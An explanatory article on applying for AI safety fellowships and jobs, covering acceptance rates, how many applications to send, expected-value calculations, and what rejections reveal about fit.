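# Applying widely and interpreting rejection in AI safety hiring

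## The advice and the job market behind it

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is small, and far more people apply for positions than get them. The usual advice to people who want to get in is to send many applications, expect most to fail, and not read much into any one rejection.

Much of this advice comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. EA funds and staffs part of the AI safety field, and many applicants have published records of their successes and failures on its discussion board, the EA Forum. 80,000 Hours (2025), the movement's best-known source of career guidance, runs a large job board. Since early 2025 it has focused its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning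 AI that could match people across most kinds of work.

The advice bundles together three claims:

- Applying is worth the effort, even at long odds. Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week AI safety research programme in London, tells people with plausible interests and background that "applying is usually worth it".
- Most applications fail, including those of strong candidates. According to *Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?*, a 2025 EA Forum post, this is "quite normal" even for very smart and motivated people.
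- A rejection is weak evidence about fit, meaning how well the person would actually do the work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, attributes the loss of many promising candidates to "quite random reasons".

Rejection can be common and still be informative. A perfectly accurate test that admitted only the best 3% of applicants would reject nearly everyone, and each rejection would correctly show that the applicant was outside that 3%. Whether to apply at those odds depends partly on how long the application takes, since a 3% chance may be well worth an hour's work but not a week's.

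### From application form to offer

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term research or training programme. MATS, one of the largest, has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort. Its summer 2026 programme offered 12 weeks of work with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and a $12,000 computing budget. About 80% of MATS alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, which helps explain the strong demand for places.

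Fellowships and employers select in stages, starting with whatever takes the least effort to assess. Applicants first fill in a form or send a CV. Those who pass usually do a work test, a sample task that takes from under an hour to several days, and then one or more interviews. Some employers add a work trial, in which the candidate does the job for a few days or longer.

Application processes vary a good deal. Pivotal's main form should take most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they want to work with. Shortlisted candidates then record a short video interview, do a task set by the mentor and have a personal interview. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes its process in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). Staff read every application by hand, then usually send a paid work test before any interview. The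 test might take five hours, and the graders don't know whose work they are grading. MATS now uses language models for much of the early sorting. The models screen out clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest against rubrics, and mentors see only the applicants who pass this stage.

Two people with the same number of rejections may have put in very different amounts of effort. One may have filled in twenty application forms, while the other did several weeks of unpaid or partly paid work.

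### Twenty applications and no offer

The best-known record of the second kind is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which a pseudonymous author posted on the EA Forum in early 2019. The author had applied for 20 positions in 12 months and received no offers. The positions were in movement building, grant-making and work on the long-term future, and the author warned that the experience might not apply to areas such as global health.

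The post lists every application, the stage it reached and the hours it took. The author pursued seventeen of them to the end, though one of those was for a grant, one employer decided not to hire anybody, and another never replied. The author dropped the other three, one because of visa problems and two just before a final trial or test.

About five of this person's applications reached a final stage. These included a two-day trial to be chief of staff to the philosopher William MacAskill and an in-person trial for a senior operations job at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Each trial took 32 hours.

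The listed hours add up to 298, which matches the author's estimate of seven to eight weeks of full-time work. Five of the twenty applications took 176 of those hours. The author guessed that finding positions, choosing between them and looking into visas would roughly double the total. Employers paid for some of the time in four of the twenty applications.

On paper the author was an outstanding candidate, who had ranked 16th of around 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications as a student. The author expected the search to be easy, because talk of a talent shortage had made EA organisations seem desperate for people. Conversations with dozens of advisers did not correct that impression. More than one seriously suggested applying to be chief operating officer of Open Philanthropy, a job that went to the person who had led operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential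 campaign. The author also took personalised invitations to apply as a sign of being halfway to being hired, but later came to see them as very weak evidence at best. Getting far in a few hiring processes then encouraged the author to keep applying.

The author did not conclude that candidates should send more applications, though people sometimes cite the post in support of applying widely. With a better idea of the competition, the author would have chosen positions more carefully and started exploring other careers earlier, or perhaps sent the same applications with lower expectations and felt less like "a total loser". The record is strong evidence that good candidates get rejected a lot. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that applying is always worth it, at least when the average application takes 15 hours.

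Other people added their own figures in the comments. One had logged about 101 hours on seven applications in 2018. Three failed, including those to Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's fellows programme, and three led to offers of a six-week internship, a place at an AI safety camp and a post in a research scholars programme at Oxford. The applicant accepted the Oxford post and withdrew the seventh application, which had already taken 44 hours because the work sample was far longer than requested. The applicant said that savings of more than $10,000 and the option of moving back in with well-off parents had made the search possible.

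Another commenter spent about 70 hours over five months on interviews and tests, plus 60 hours on a work trial at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and received offers from the Centre and from an AI research group. The employers paid about $3,000 in total for that time. A third, a graduate of one of the world's top universities, reported more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, along with worsening depression and anxiety.

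These accounts are not a random sample. One commenter remarked that the person who writes such a post is more likely to be the outlier than the median. The manager of Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment round for research analysts suspected that the hours and the number of applications were atypical, but confirmed that the round had turned down "tons of applicants with quite impressive resumes". The replies are also skewed, since both people who reported offers had gone on to work at EA organisations, where they were more likely to be reading the Forum. These accounts show what can happen to a capable applicant, but we need figures from the organisations to know how often it happens.

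### Fellowship odds

MATS has the longest public record of acceptance rates. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7%.

These three figures are roughly comparable because each counts everyone who applied. Many other figures don't. The 2025 rate rises to about 7% if it excludes people who didn't complete every stage. In 2026, 804 applicants reached mentor review, and about 16% of those received an offer. Most of the nearly fourfold difference between that 16% and the previous year's 4.3% comes from the choice of denominator, not from MATS becoming easier to enter. Even the 7% and the 16% aren't comparable, because the first excludes people who didn't finish the application and the second excludes people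 MATS had already screened out.

Programmes can also count acceptances differently. One that counts offers will report a higher rate than one that counts the people who turn up, because some people decline their offers. The 5.7% also excludes the 63 people MATS put on a waiting list in 2026.

An average can hide differences within a programme as well. Of the people who had ticked MATS's empirical research track, 6.4% received an offer; for compute infrastructure it was 2.2%. (Applicants could tick several tracks, so these groups overlap.)

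Other fellowships have acceptance rates in the same range or lower. Pivotal puts its rate at about 3% and that of similar programmes at 1–5%. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems work together, chose 14 PhD fellows from 240 applications this year, about 6% (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). In an earlier round, ERA, a summer research programme, took 31 people from 631 applications, about 5%. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pays no stipend, is less selective and accepted around 18% of applicants in autumn 2025.

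Demand for places has jumped, but the number of places has grown too. GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist* (2024), a job advert from an AI governance institute, mentions a rise from 300 to 1,500 fellowship applications per cohort in a single year. Kairos, which organises SPAR, counted 6,000 applications in a 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months before. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In the discussion under its post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal roughly guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed largely constant for about two years.

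That is only a guess, though MATS's last two summers fit it better than they fit a continuing decline. The big drop came earlier, from an unusually high acceptance rate when the programme was new and few people had heard of it.

### Odds for full-time jobs

Employers publish much less than fellowships do, and the most detailed record is several years old. *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022) analyses recruitment at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from January 2021 to April 2022. CEA's main hiring rounds drew an average of 54 applications each, and it first reported hiring 2.4% of applicants. A commenter pointed out that this left out a round in which CEA had hired nobody. Seven hires from seven rounds of that size come to about 1.9%, which CEA agreed was the more useful number.

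In one of those rounds, for a product manager, 52 people applied, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, 7 reached a longer interview, 2 did a work trial and 1 (about 2% of applicants) got the job. Technology companies hired about 4% of applicants for the same kind of role.

If each application had an independent 1.9% chance of success, an average applicant who made 20 applications would get no offer about two-thirds of the time. This makes the 2019 author's result look much less strange, though reaching five final stages suggests their chances were well above average.

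Newer figures point to longer odds, mostly because more people apply. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) described applying for about 25 EA-aligned roles between January and July 2025. Most drew 300 to 400 applicants, and one, at Open Philanthropy, drew more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that the five rounds she had run there drew between 91 and 137 applicants each. If each round filled one post, the hiring rate was around 1% at 80,000 Hours and about 0.3% for the typical role Ball applied for.

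The fullest recent account of a single hiring round comes from outside AI safety, from Mieux Donner, a small French organisation with EA roots that steers donations to effective charities. Its *From job posting to hire* (2026) reports that 424 people applied and 189 passed the written application. Some then dropped out, many of them before the long practical task, which 163 people entered and 27 passed. Nine reached the final interview, four met the standard and three got jobs, or 0.7% of those who applied.

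Employers outside EA also receive many applications. Ashby, a recruiting-software company, reports an average of more than 300 applications per hire in its data, three times the 2021 level. The figure comes from a press release, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that much of the recent crowding has little to do with AI safety or EA.

A serious applicant's chances are better than these rates imply, because many applications are not serious. One commenter told Ball that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy would have been nonsense or very low effort. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 also notes more low-quality candidates coming through its job board than in 2024. But removing those 800 applications only improves the odds from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 400.

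For newcomers, the bigger difficulty may be how few of the jobs are open to them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small project that collects vacancies directly from employers' hiring systems, found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out the leading AI companies and any job that was never advertised, so it understates what is available. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships this year, many of them junior.

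## How many applications to make, and when to stop

People who advise applying widely often give a number, and the numbers differ. In *How to actually get a job*, from the 2026 edition of its career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that finding one good job early in a career can easily take 20 to 100 leads. A lead is any opportunity that might turn into a job, such as an advertised post, a friend who might know of an opening, or a side project that someone might pay for. 80,000 Hours calls 20 rejections normal and gives the example of a radio journalist who applied for 70 positions when starting out and got one serious offer.

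Some leads are far more likely to succeed than others. 80,000 Hours estimates that a reply to a job-board advert has about a 1% chance of success and an unsolicited CV about 1 in 1,000. Both are rough guesses about jobs in general, though the first is close to recent hiring rates at EA organisations. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends relying mainly on referrals, in which someone the employer trusts puts the candidate forward, and using adverts as a supplement. A search with its 20 to 100 leads would then involve fewer application forms than leads.

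In their 2022 EA Forum post *Don’t think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael Aird and Akash suggest about 20 applications a year for people who are looking for work and about 5 for people who expect to stay where they are. They think 50 is probably too many. The views are mostly Aird's, and he has sat on several hiring committees.

The main argument for applying widely is that a first form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, and people can easily spend longer than that deciding whether to fill it in. They are also bad at predicting which jobs they will get. Aird advises finding out by applying, and leaving the hard thinking until an employer sends a long work test or makes an offer. A failed application can still teach people something about the work, or lead an employer to remember them for another job. Aird applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and got two offers, both for jobs that had not looked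 like a good fit. One of the employers changed the role to suit him.

Employers mostly welcome speculative applications. Aird guesses that they would be happy to hear from anyone with a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting, partly because marking a two-hour work test takes only about ten minutes. A commenter who recruits for Open Philanthropy described searching its list of past applicants to help fill jobs elsewhere. One person it had turned down got a think-tank job this way, which soon led to an influential role in the White House. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), by Richards, Kathuria and colleagues, another Open Philanthropy recruiter was as happy with applicants who were less than 10% likely to accept as with those who were over 90% likely, but hoped that candidates in the later stages would be at least 50% likely to accept.

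One commenter on Aird's post disagreed, arguing that when employers receive many applications, they have less time for the good ones and reject some of them by mistake. Even if employers don't mind the extra work, applying widely may not be a good use of an applicant's time.

### What 20 applications buy

If each application has the same chance of success, p, and the results are independent, then the chance that all n applications fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one offer is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

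| Chance per application | 5 applications | 20 applications | 50 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3.5% | 16% | 51% | 83% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

In late 2025, Pivotal estimated its acceptance rate at 3.5%. At that rate, 20 applications give a slightly better than even chance of at least one acceptance. At 1%, it takes 69 applications to reach an even chance.

Aird calls his number "pretty made up" and bases it on what he did himself. His hit rate, the share of his applications that led to an offer, was 10%. At that rate, 20 applications are usually enough to get an offer. But someone who replies to adverts with a 1% hit rate usually won't get one even from 50 applications, which Aird considers too many.

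The formula also applies the average chance to everyone. Suppose half of applicants have a 7% chance with each application and the other half have none. The average is still 3.5%, but after 20 applications only about 38% of people have an offer, compared with 51% if everyone's chance were the same. Another 20 applications would raise the 51% to 76%, but the 38% only to 47%, because most people still without an offer never had a chance. Nobody knows how unequal the real chances are, but they surely differ. One person's results aren't independent either, since the same CV and references go to every programme.

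*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* gives a much higher estimate, that it typically takes 100 to 200 applications or more to get a job of any kind. A commenter replied that nobody can write that many good applications, and suspected that such figures include people who apply only to keep their unemployment benefits.

*How do jobseekers search for jobs?* (Dalton and Groen, 2020) analysed a 2018 US survey of unemployed people. Of those who had sent 1 to 10 applications in the previous two months, 27% had received a job offer since they last worked. The share was 31% for people who had sent 21 to 80, and 20% for those who had sent 81 or more. If every application had the same chance of success and five gave 27% of people an offer, 50 would give nearly everybody one.

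This result doesn't show that extra applications are useless. People with poor prospects may send more of them, and people in a hurry may choose less carefully, as Dalton and Groen point out. The survey also missed people who had already accepted an offer and started work. But the result is a good reason not to treat the table above as a forecast.

### Pivotal's calculator

Whether one more application is worth making depends on what an offer would be worth and what the time could otherwise be used for, as well as on the odds. Pivotal built a calculator for this decision and explained it in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* The expected value (EV) of applying is:

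EV = P × (stipend value + intangible value − value of the alternative) + information value − cost of applying

P is the applicant's own chance of getting in. The stipend value includes about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. The intangible value covers mentorship, contacts and the good the person expects to do. The alternative is what they would earn or achieve without the fellowship. Pivotal sets the information value, which is what someone learns from applying, at a token £10. The cost is the number of hours multiplied by what the applicant thinks an hour is worth.

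Pivotal gives two fictional examples. The table works them through, with the professional's application taking either three hours or two.

| | Undergraduate, 4 hours | Professional, 3 hours | Professional, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Stipend and expenses | £7,500 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Intangible value | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Alternative | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
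| Net value of a place | £12,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Net value × chance | £250 | £150 | £150 |
| Information value | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 | £120 |
| **Expected value** | **+£180** | **−£20** | **+£40** |

The undergraduate should apply despite the low chance of getting in, because applying is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.6%. The professional is five times as likely to get in but has much less to gain, and needs a chance of about 11% to justify three hours of work. Pivotal suggests that people in this position send a short, targeted application.

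The results depend heavily on the intangible value, which Pivotal considers both the largest part of the benefit and very hard to estimate. If the professional put it at £12,000 instead of £10,000, the result for the three-hour application would rise from −£20 to +£180. If the alternative is worth more than the fellowship, the formula gives a place a negative net value, so a higher chance of acceptance makes applying look worse. In reality, the applicant could decline the offer and lose only the time spent applying.

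One discouraged reader objected that many applicants are already sending as many applications as they can manage, so an hour spent on Pivotal's takes time from another that may have better odds. Pivotal replied that applicants can account for this in the value they put on their time, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters much more because it takes over 100 times as many hours. That is a fair reply to someone choosing between applying and a free evening, but someone choosing between two applications still needs to work out the value of both.

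The reader also suspected that a few applicants are likely to get in and most have almost no chance. Pivotal had already warned that applicants are not random draws from the pool and advised them to compare themselves with past fellows, but it didn't directly answer the reader's point. In its reply, it guessed that the bar for the last person admitted had stayed about the same.

Finally, the reader argued that a string of rejections is demotivating. Pivotal agreed, and suggested that someone who finds applying very unpleasant might value their time at £200 an hour. At that rate, the undergraduate's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540.

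Pivotal's closing advice to readers who doubt the calculator's result is to apply either way, trusting their gut if the result is "don't apply" and the numbers if it is "apply". This lopsidedness isn't surprising, since Pivotal wants applicants, but the calculator is more useful to people who are willing to accept either answer.

The calculation also works better one stage at a time. Another commenter on *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* gave the example of a job worth $20,000 to an applicant with a 1% chance of getting it, which makes the expected benefit $200. If the applicant's time is worth $20 an hour, a one-hour form takes $20 worth of time, while the full 40-hour process would take $800 worth. Filling in the form is clearly worthwhile, and the applicant can decide about the longer stages after reaching them, when the odds will be better.

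### The costs in time, money and morale

It now takes less work to apply to several fellowships at once. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) reports about 60 hours of work on applications to seven programmes, which led to three offers. The MATS application took 22 hours and was rejected, while the ERA application took three and a half and led to an offer. Much of the MATS application could be reused elsewhere, and Astra, another fellowship, accepted the same coding test and references. The applicant already had a first-author paper, so others shouldn't expect the same success, but the hours are a useful guide to the work involved.

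Applying for a full-time job can take much longer. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with people who hire for it. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals had put hundreds of hours into their career change, including courses and conferences as well as applications.

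Not everyone can apply widely. For *Thank You For Your Time*, Michaels (2024) surveyed 91 people looking for jobs at EA organisations and interviewed 19 of them. Several said their savings were running out. Some could not take time off work or away from their families for the later stages, and one had no reliable computer at home and could apply only from work.

Of the 84 people who told Michaels how they felt about their search, 75 (89%) expressed negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Michaels recruited them through EA job-search groups, had no comparison group, and suspects that job hunting is hard on people everywhere. The survey shows that distress is common among its respondents, but not that applying to EA organisations is worse than applying elsewhere.

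*The cost of rejection* (Daystar Eld, 2021) draws on more than two years of Eld's work as a therapist for the EA and rationalist communities. Eld's clients found rejection especially painful when they admired the organisation, thought the job was important for the world, and could name only a handful of other places they wanted to work. Some lost the motivation to keep trying. Therapists mostly see people who are struggling, so this can't tell us how common the problem is. Eld didn't want people to stop applying, but asked employers to publish their success rates so that applicants with limited emotional energy could choose where to apply.

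Dee Kathuria, a recruiting consultant at Open Philanthropy, tried Aird's approach as a job seeker and burnt out halfway through. Kathuria then volunteered at several organisations, chose roles more carefully, and found a job after five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours. Aird replied in the recruiters' thread that his advice applied only to short initial applications, and that some people had probably taken it too far after reading just the title. He still thought the post had done more good than harm.

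### Referrals and closed rounds

80,000 Hours justifies its emphasis on referrals partly by citing that 30–50% of workers across the whole labour market report having found their job through a connection. On the EA Forum, someone who works on building the AI safety field guessed that organisations fill 30–50% of paid AI safety roles without a traditional open round. Besides referrals, that share includes volunteers who become staff, small contracts that grow, and people who raise money for their own projects. A commenter thought the share was over 80% for senior jobs but only about 20% for junior ones.

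Employers also differ in how they fill roles. Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in the recruiters' thread that it fills a large majority of its roles through applications, and that he ignores or declines most unsolicited pitches. But one person who hires commented on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that they would exhaust their professional networks before running a full hiring round.

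If these guesses are roughly right, a senior person who relies on adverts will miss most of the jobs, while a recent graduate will miss relatively few. Senior people are also more likely to have former colleagues who can vouch for their work, which 80,000 Hours considers the ideal kind of referral. For someone with no contacts, the first step is to ask people in the field for a short conversation about their work, and then for introductions if it goes well. Several of Michaels's interviewees got more job interviews after they shifted their effort from applying to contacting people. They also thought big conferences were important, but had not found them useful so far.

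A newcomer can also give an employer direct evidence of their ability. 80,000 Hours recommends spending a weekend on a problem the organisation has. When 80,000 Hours was hiring a web engineer, one applicant sent in a redesigned version of its career quiz and immediately became one of the top candidates, despite being in high school. A weekend is a lot to spend on a 1% chance, so this makes most sense for a few favourite jobs.

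### Starting without an offer

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) recommends looking for useful work and offering to do it for free, which its author began doing after about seven months of mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. The method is to pick a risk, find out who is working on it, and send them a specific offer of help. The advice is meant only for people who expect powerful AI soon, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough money to live on.

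The money condition rules out many people. One commenter recommended having savings for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond what the plan requires, and advised against doing this as a first job. Others thought people with dependants should put earning money first. The approach also suits some kinds of work better than others. Someone can fix an organisation's website without permission, but lobbying takes contacts and credentials, and people who do it badly can cause harm.

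Free work may not lead to paid work, even for people who can afford to do it. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes redesigning an events page for one AI safety organisation and rebuilding a website for another, while earning a living from commercial web design. After six months, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. Volunteer work can also be hard to get, as one professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* found.

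A supporter of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* had handed an organisation to a volunteer who had proved competent. Ben West, who hires generalists, told Marais that candidates should clearly demonstrate success at the work they want to be hired for. For most people, the realistic way to do this is probably a small project alongside a paid job. One commenter suggested four to eight hours a week, which leaves time for the occasional application.

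### When to stop

Kathuria's rule of thumb was to change course or give up after about 100 hours without progress or an encouraging signal. The right number of hours depends on a person's savings, free time and motivation. Kathuria also asks whether another 100 to 200 hours would meaningfully change the odds, which is a better question than how much time has already gone into the search. 80,000 Hours bases its checkpoints on how many interviews a person has reached.

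Richards would hold out for longer. He spent hundreds of hours applying for about 80 jobs before he found his current one, would put in at least as much effort again, and thinks more people apply too little than too much. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) is by another applicant who kept going, and who later reported about nine more rejections and three acceptances. But all three of these people eventually succeeded, and people who sent 80 applications and got nothing are less likely to give advice to job seekers.

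An hours limit is easier to keep with a fallback. 80,000 Hours suggests applying for backup jobs at the same time as ambitious ones, and warns that jobs at exciting nonprofits don't count as backups because they are very competitive too. Another participant in the recruiters' thread splits application time in advance, with 70% for the jobs they most want, 20% for stepping stones and 10% for jobs that would meet immediate needs such as a salary.

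## What a rejection says about fit

Whether to keep applying also depends on what an applicant can infer about fit from past rejections. A rejection may be weak evidence of poor fit because nearly everyone gets one, including people who would do the work well, or because selectors misjudge people.

A shortage of places alone makes a rejection weak evidence of poor fit. Suppose 30% of a programme's applicants would do well, and it has places for only a tenth of those. Even if the selectors pick the best applicants, they reject 90% of those who would do well. Someone who had a 30% chance of being in that group before the rejection still has a 28% chance after it.

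Bayes' rule gives the general calculation:

odds of being a strong candidate after a rejection = odds before × (chance that a strong candidate fails ÷ chance that a weak one fails)

Suppose strong candidates get offers 10% of the time and weak ones 1%, and someone starts 50% confident of being strong, which is odds of 1 to 1. A rejection multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, and confidence falls to 48%. Twenty independent rejections multiply the odds by about 0.15, and confidence falls to 13%. An offer multiplies the odds by ten, so one offer after nineteen rejections would raise confidence to 62%.

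The table starts from 50% each time and varies the chances of an offer.

| Strong candidates' chance | Weak candidates' chance | After 1 rejection | After 20 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 49% | 37% |
| 10% | 5% | 49% | 25% |

If strong candidates have a 3% chance of being accepted and others have 0.3%, selectors still favour strong candidates tenfold, but places are so scarce that even twenty rejections leave a lot of doubt. At 10% and 5%, selectors are worse at telling candidates apart. Twenty rejections matter in all of these cases, though a single one hardly does. The starting estimate also matters. Someone with good reason to start at 80% would still be at 37% after twenty rejections at the original odds.

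### Rejections with a shared cause

The fall to 13% assumes that every rejection is a fresh judgement, but a single bad CV can cause all twenty.

Suppose half of strong candidates have a CV that hides their ability, so they get offers only 1% of the time, just like weak candidates. The other half get offers 19% of the time, which keeps the average for strong candidates at 10%. One rejection still lowers confidence that a candidate is strong to 48%, but twenty now lower it only to about 34%. A strong candidate with twenty rejections almost certainly has the bad CV, so further rejections barely lower that confidence.

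*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rejections overlap when employers share a screening company. The company, pymetrics, scored applicants for 156 employers on how they played a set of online games. It reused a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect several applications. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended against 4% every time, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only meant that a human would probably look at the application.

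Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the rejections looked independent of one another. But the original researchers had tried to make the CVs equally appealing, so the result can't show what happens to a real applicant whose CV is weaker than other applicants'.

AI safety programmes could move towards the pymetrics pattern if more of them hand early sorting to language models, as MATS has. Using different models might not fully prevent this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes tend to be correlated.

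### How far the applications got

Someone who counts only offers ignores most of the evidence about their fit. Suppose strong candidates get interviews from 40% of their applications and weak ones from 10%. A weak candidate would have about a 12% chance of getting no interviews from twenty applications, and a strong one less than a 1 in 25,000 chance. Someone who began 50% confident that they were a strong candidate would therefore fall to well under 1% after getting no interviews. That result would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the applications, but the problem could be a bad CV rather than poor fit. Five interviews from the twenty applications would instead raise their confidence to 70%.

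Reaching final rounds is more encouraging still. Suppose strong candidates reach the final round 30% of the time and weak ones 3%, and a third of finalists in both groups get the job. The chances of an offer are then 10% and 1%, as before. Twenty applications without an offer would, on their own, lower a person's confidence that they are a strong candidate to 13%. If five of the twenty reached a final round, that confidence rises above 99%. Real cases are less clear-cut, because people don't divide neatly into strong and weak and employers' judgements overlap. But the medical graduate who reached about five final stages in 2018 had much better evidence of ability than the lack of offers suggests.

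80,000 Hours bases its checkpoints on the same idea:

- After more than 20 applications with no interview, ask someone in the field to review the application materials.
- After more than five interviews without getting any further, reassess the approach and do a mock interview, ideally with someone who has hired people.
- After ten interviews, with a couple of late stages but no offer, keep going.

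80,000 Hours suggests that someone who can't find a mistake at either of the first two checkpoints may be a poor fit for the jobs and should consider a different type of role. It recommends patience with final rounds because 3 to 10 people often reach them. Someone who reached five final rounds, each with five equally good finalists, would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting no offer.

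These thresholds depend on how early employers interview. Coefficient Giving usually sends a work test first, so an invitation to the test is already a good sign. If employers interview only 5% of applicants, an average applicant has a 36% chance of getting no interview from twenty applications.

Michael Aird and Akash also consider one rejection a small amount of data, and many rejections for the same type of role "a decent bit of evidence". Getting far in a single work test counts as evidence too. Organisations that had quickly turned Aird down have since invited him to apply for more senior roles.

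Kathuria, the recruiting consultant, said in the recruiters' thread that later rejections had been the most informative, though noisy. By then a candidate has seen more of the work and knows which stages went well, but the rejection itself may be very weak evidence about fit, because everyone left is a serious candidate.

To a candidate, a rejection for poor fit can look the same as a rejection for a poor application. Calum Richards, the GiveWell recruiter, once failed an organisation's first review because his short answers showed too little evidence of commitment to effective altruism. He had been involved in it for nearly a decade but hadn't realised he needed to say so, and he learned the reason only a year later. He also noted that GiveWell might turn down a good researcher for lacking an unusual trait that matters mainly at GiveWell. Most rejections come without useful feedback, so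 candidates have to infer the cause from the stage at which they are usually rejected. Someone who rarely gets a work test but passes when they do probably has a problem with their CV or written answers. Repeatedly failing work tests gives a candidate more reason to doubt their fit for that kind of work.

### How well selection scores predict performance

The most relevant evidence on AI safety selectors is MATS (2026), a website with 31 analyses of MATS's selection data. The site has no named author and no statement of official status. One method note mentions an instruction file of the kind programmers write for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system may have done much of the work. The summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

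Applicants to three MATS cohorts took the same commercial coding test. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the scores predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the scores hardly correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly. The samples had only 57, 70 and 71 fellows, so chance could easily shift each correlation by 0.2.

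Adding more information from the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education and relevant experience, and in the two later cohorts with reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these accounted for 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the first cohort (57 fellows), 34% in the second (67) and 26% in the third (55). (The text beside the table gives the figure as under 25%, which is true only of the first cohort.) These percentages are probably too high, because with nine predictors and 55 people, even random numbers would account for about 17% of the variation on average.

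Some of the unexplained variation may come from the ratings rather than from bad selection. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, such as research execution and knowledge of AI safety, and the four scores were correlated. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences the judgement of each quality. A fellow's performance also depends on the project and the mentor, which selectors can't assess from an application.

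Selectors within MATS disagree with one another too. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 of one mentor's trainees who applied in 2026. Of the 14 who failed the central screen, eight (57%) still made a mentor's list of preferred applicants, mostly through that mentor's separate process, compared with five of the nine who passed (56%). The mentor already knew these people, so this isn't a fair test of the screen, but it shows how much can depend on who judges. Mentors also look for different things. Those who study the internal workings of AI models gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while those who work on overseeing models favoured software engineering and soft skills.

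Two student EA groups have run similar checks on their introductory fellowships, which are discussion courses rather than research jobs. Organisers at Yale compared interview scores with how involved fellows later became in the group. Across four cohorts of at most 17 fellows, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.10, and the group stopped recommending selective admission. At the London School of Economics, application scores accounted for about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance. The most useful part of the application was the interview, a group discussion much like the fellowship itself. Written evidence of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't help predict overall performance.

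Selection for ordinary jobs works better than the Yale and MATS coding results might suggest, but still not very well. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that common hiring methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. A job seeker in the recruiters' thread quoted older estimates that job performance has a correlation of 0.54 with work tests and 0.51 with structured interviews. Even a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in performance unexplained.

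### Range restriction

The main objection to the MATS and Yale findings is that they cover only people who got in, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Scores also vary less among people who have already been selected, which shrinks correlations. Statisticians call this range restriction.

A score can be much less correlated with performance among the people admitted than among all applicants. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% by score. If score and performance both follow a bell curve, the correlation among those admitted is only about 0.21. That would be hard to distinguish from zero in a study of 60 fellows.

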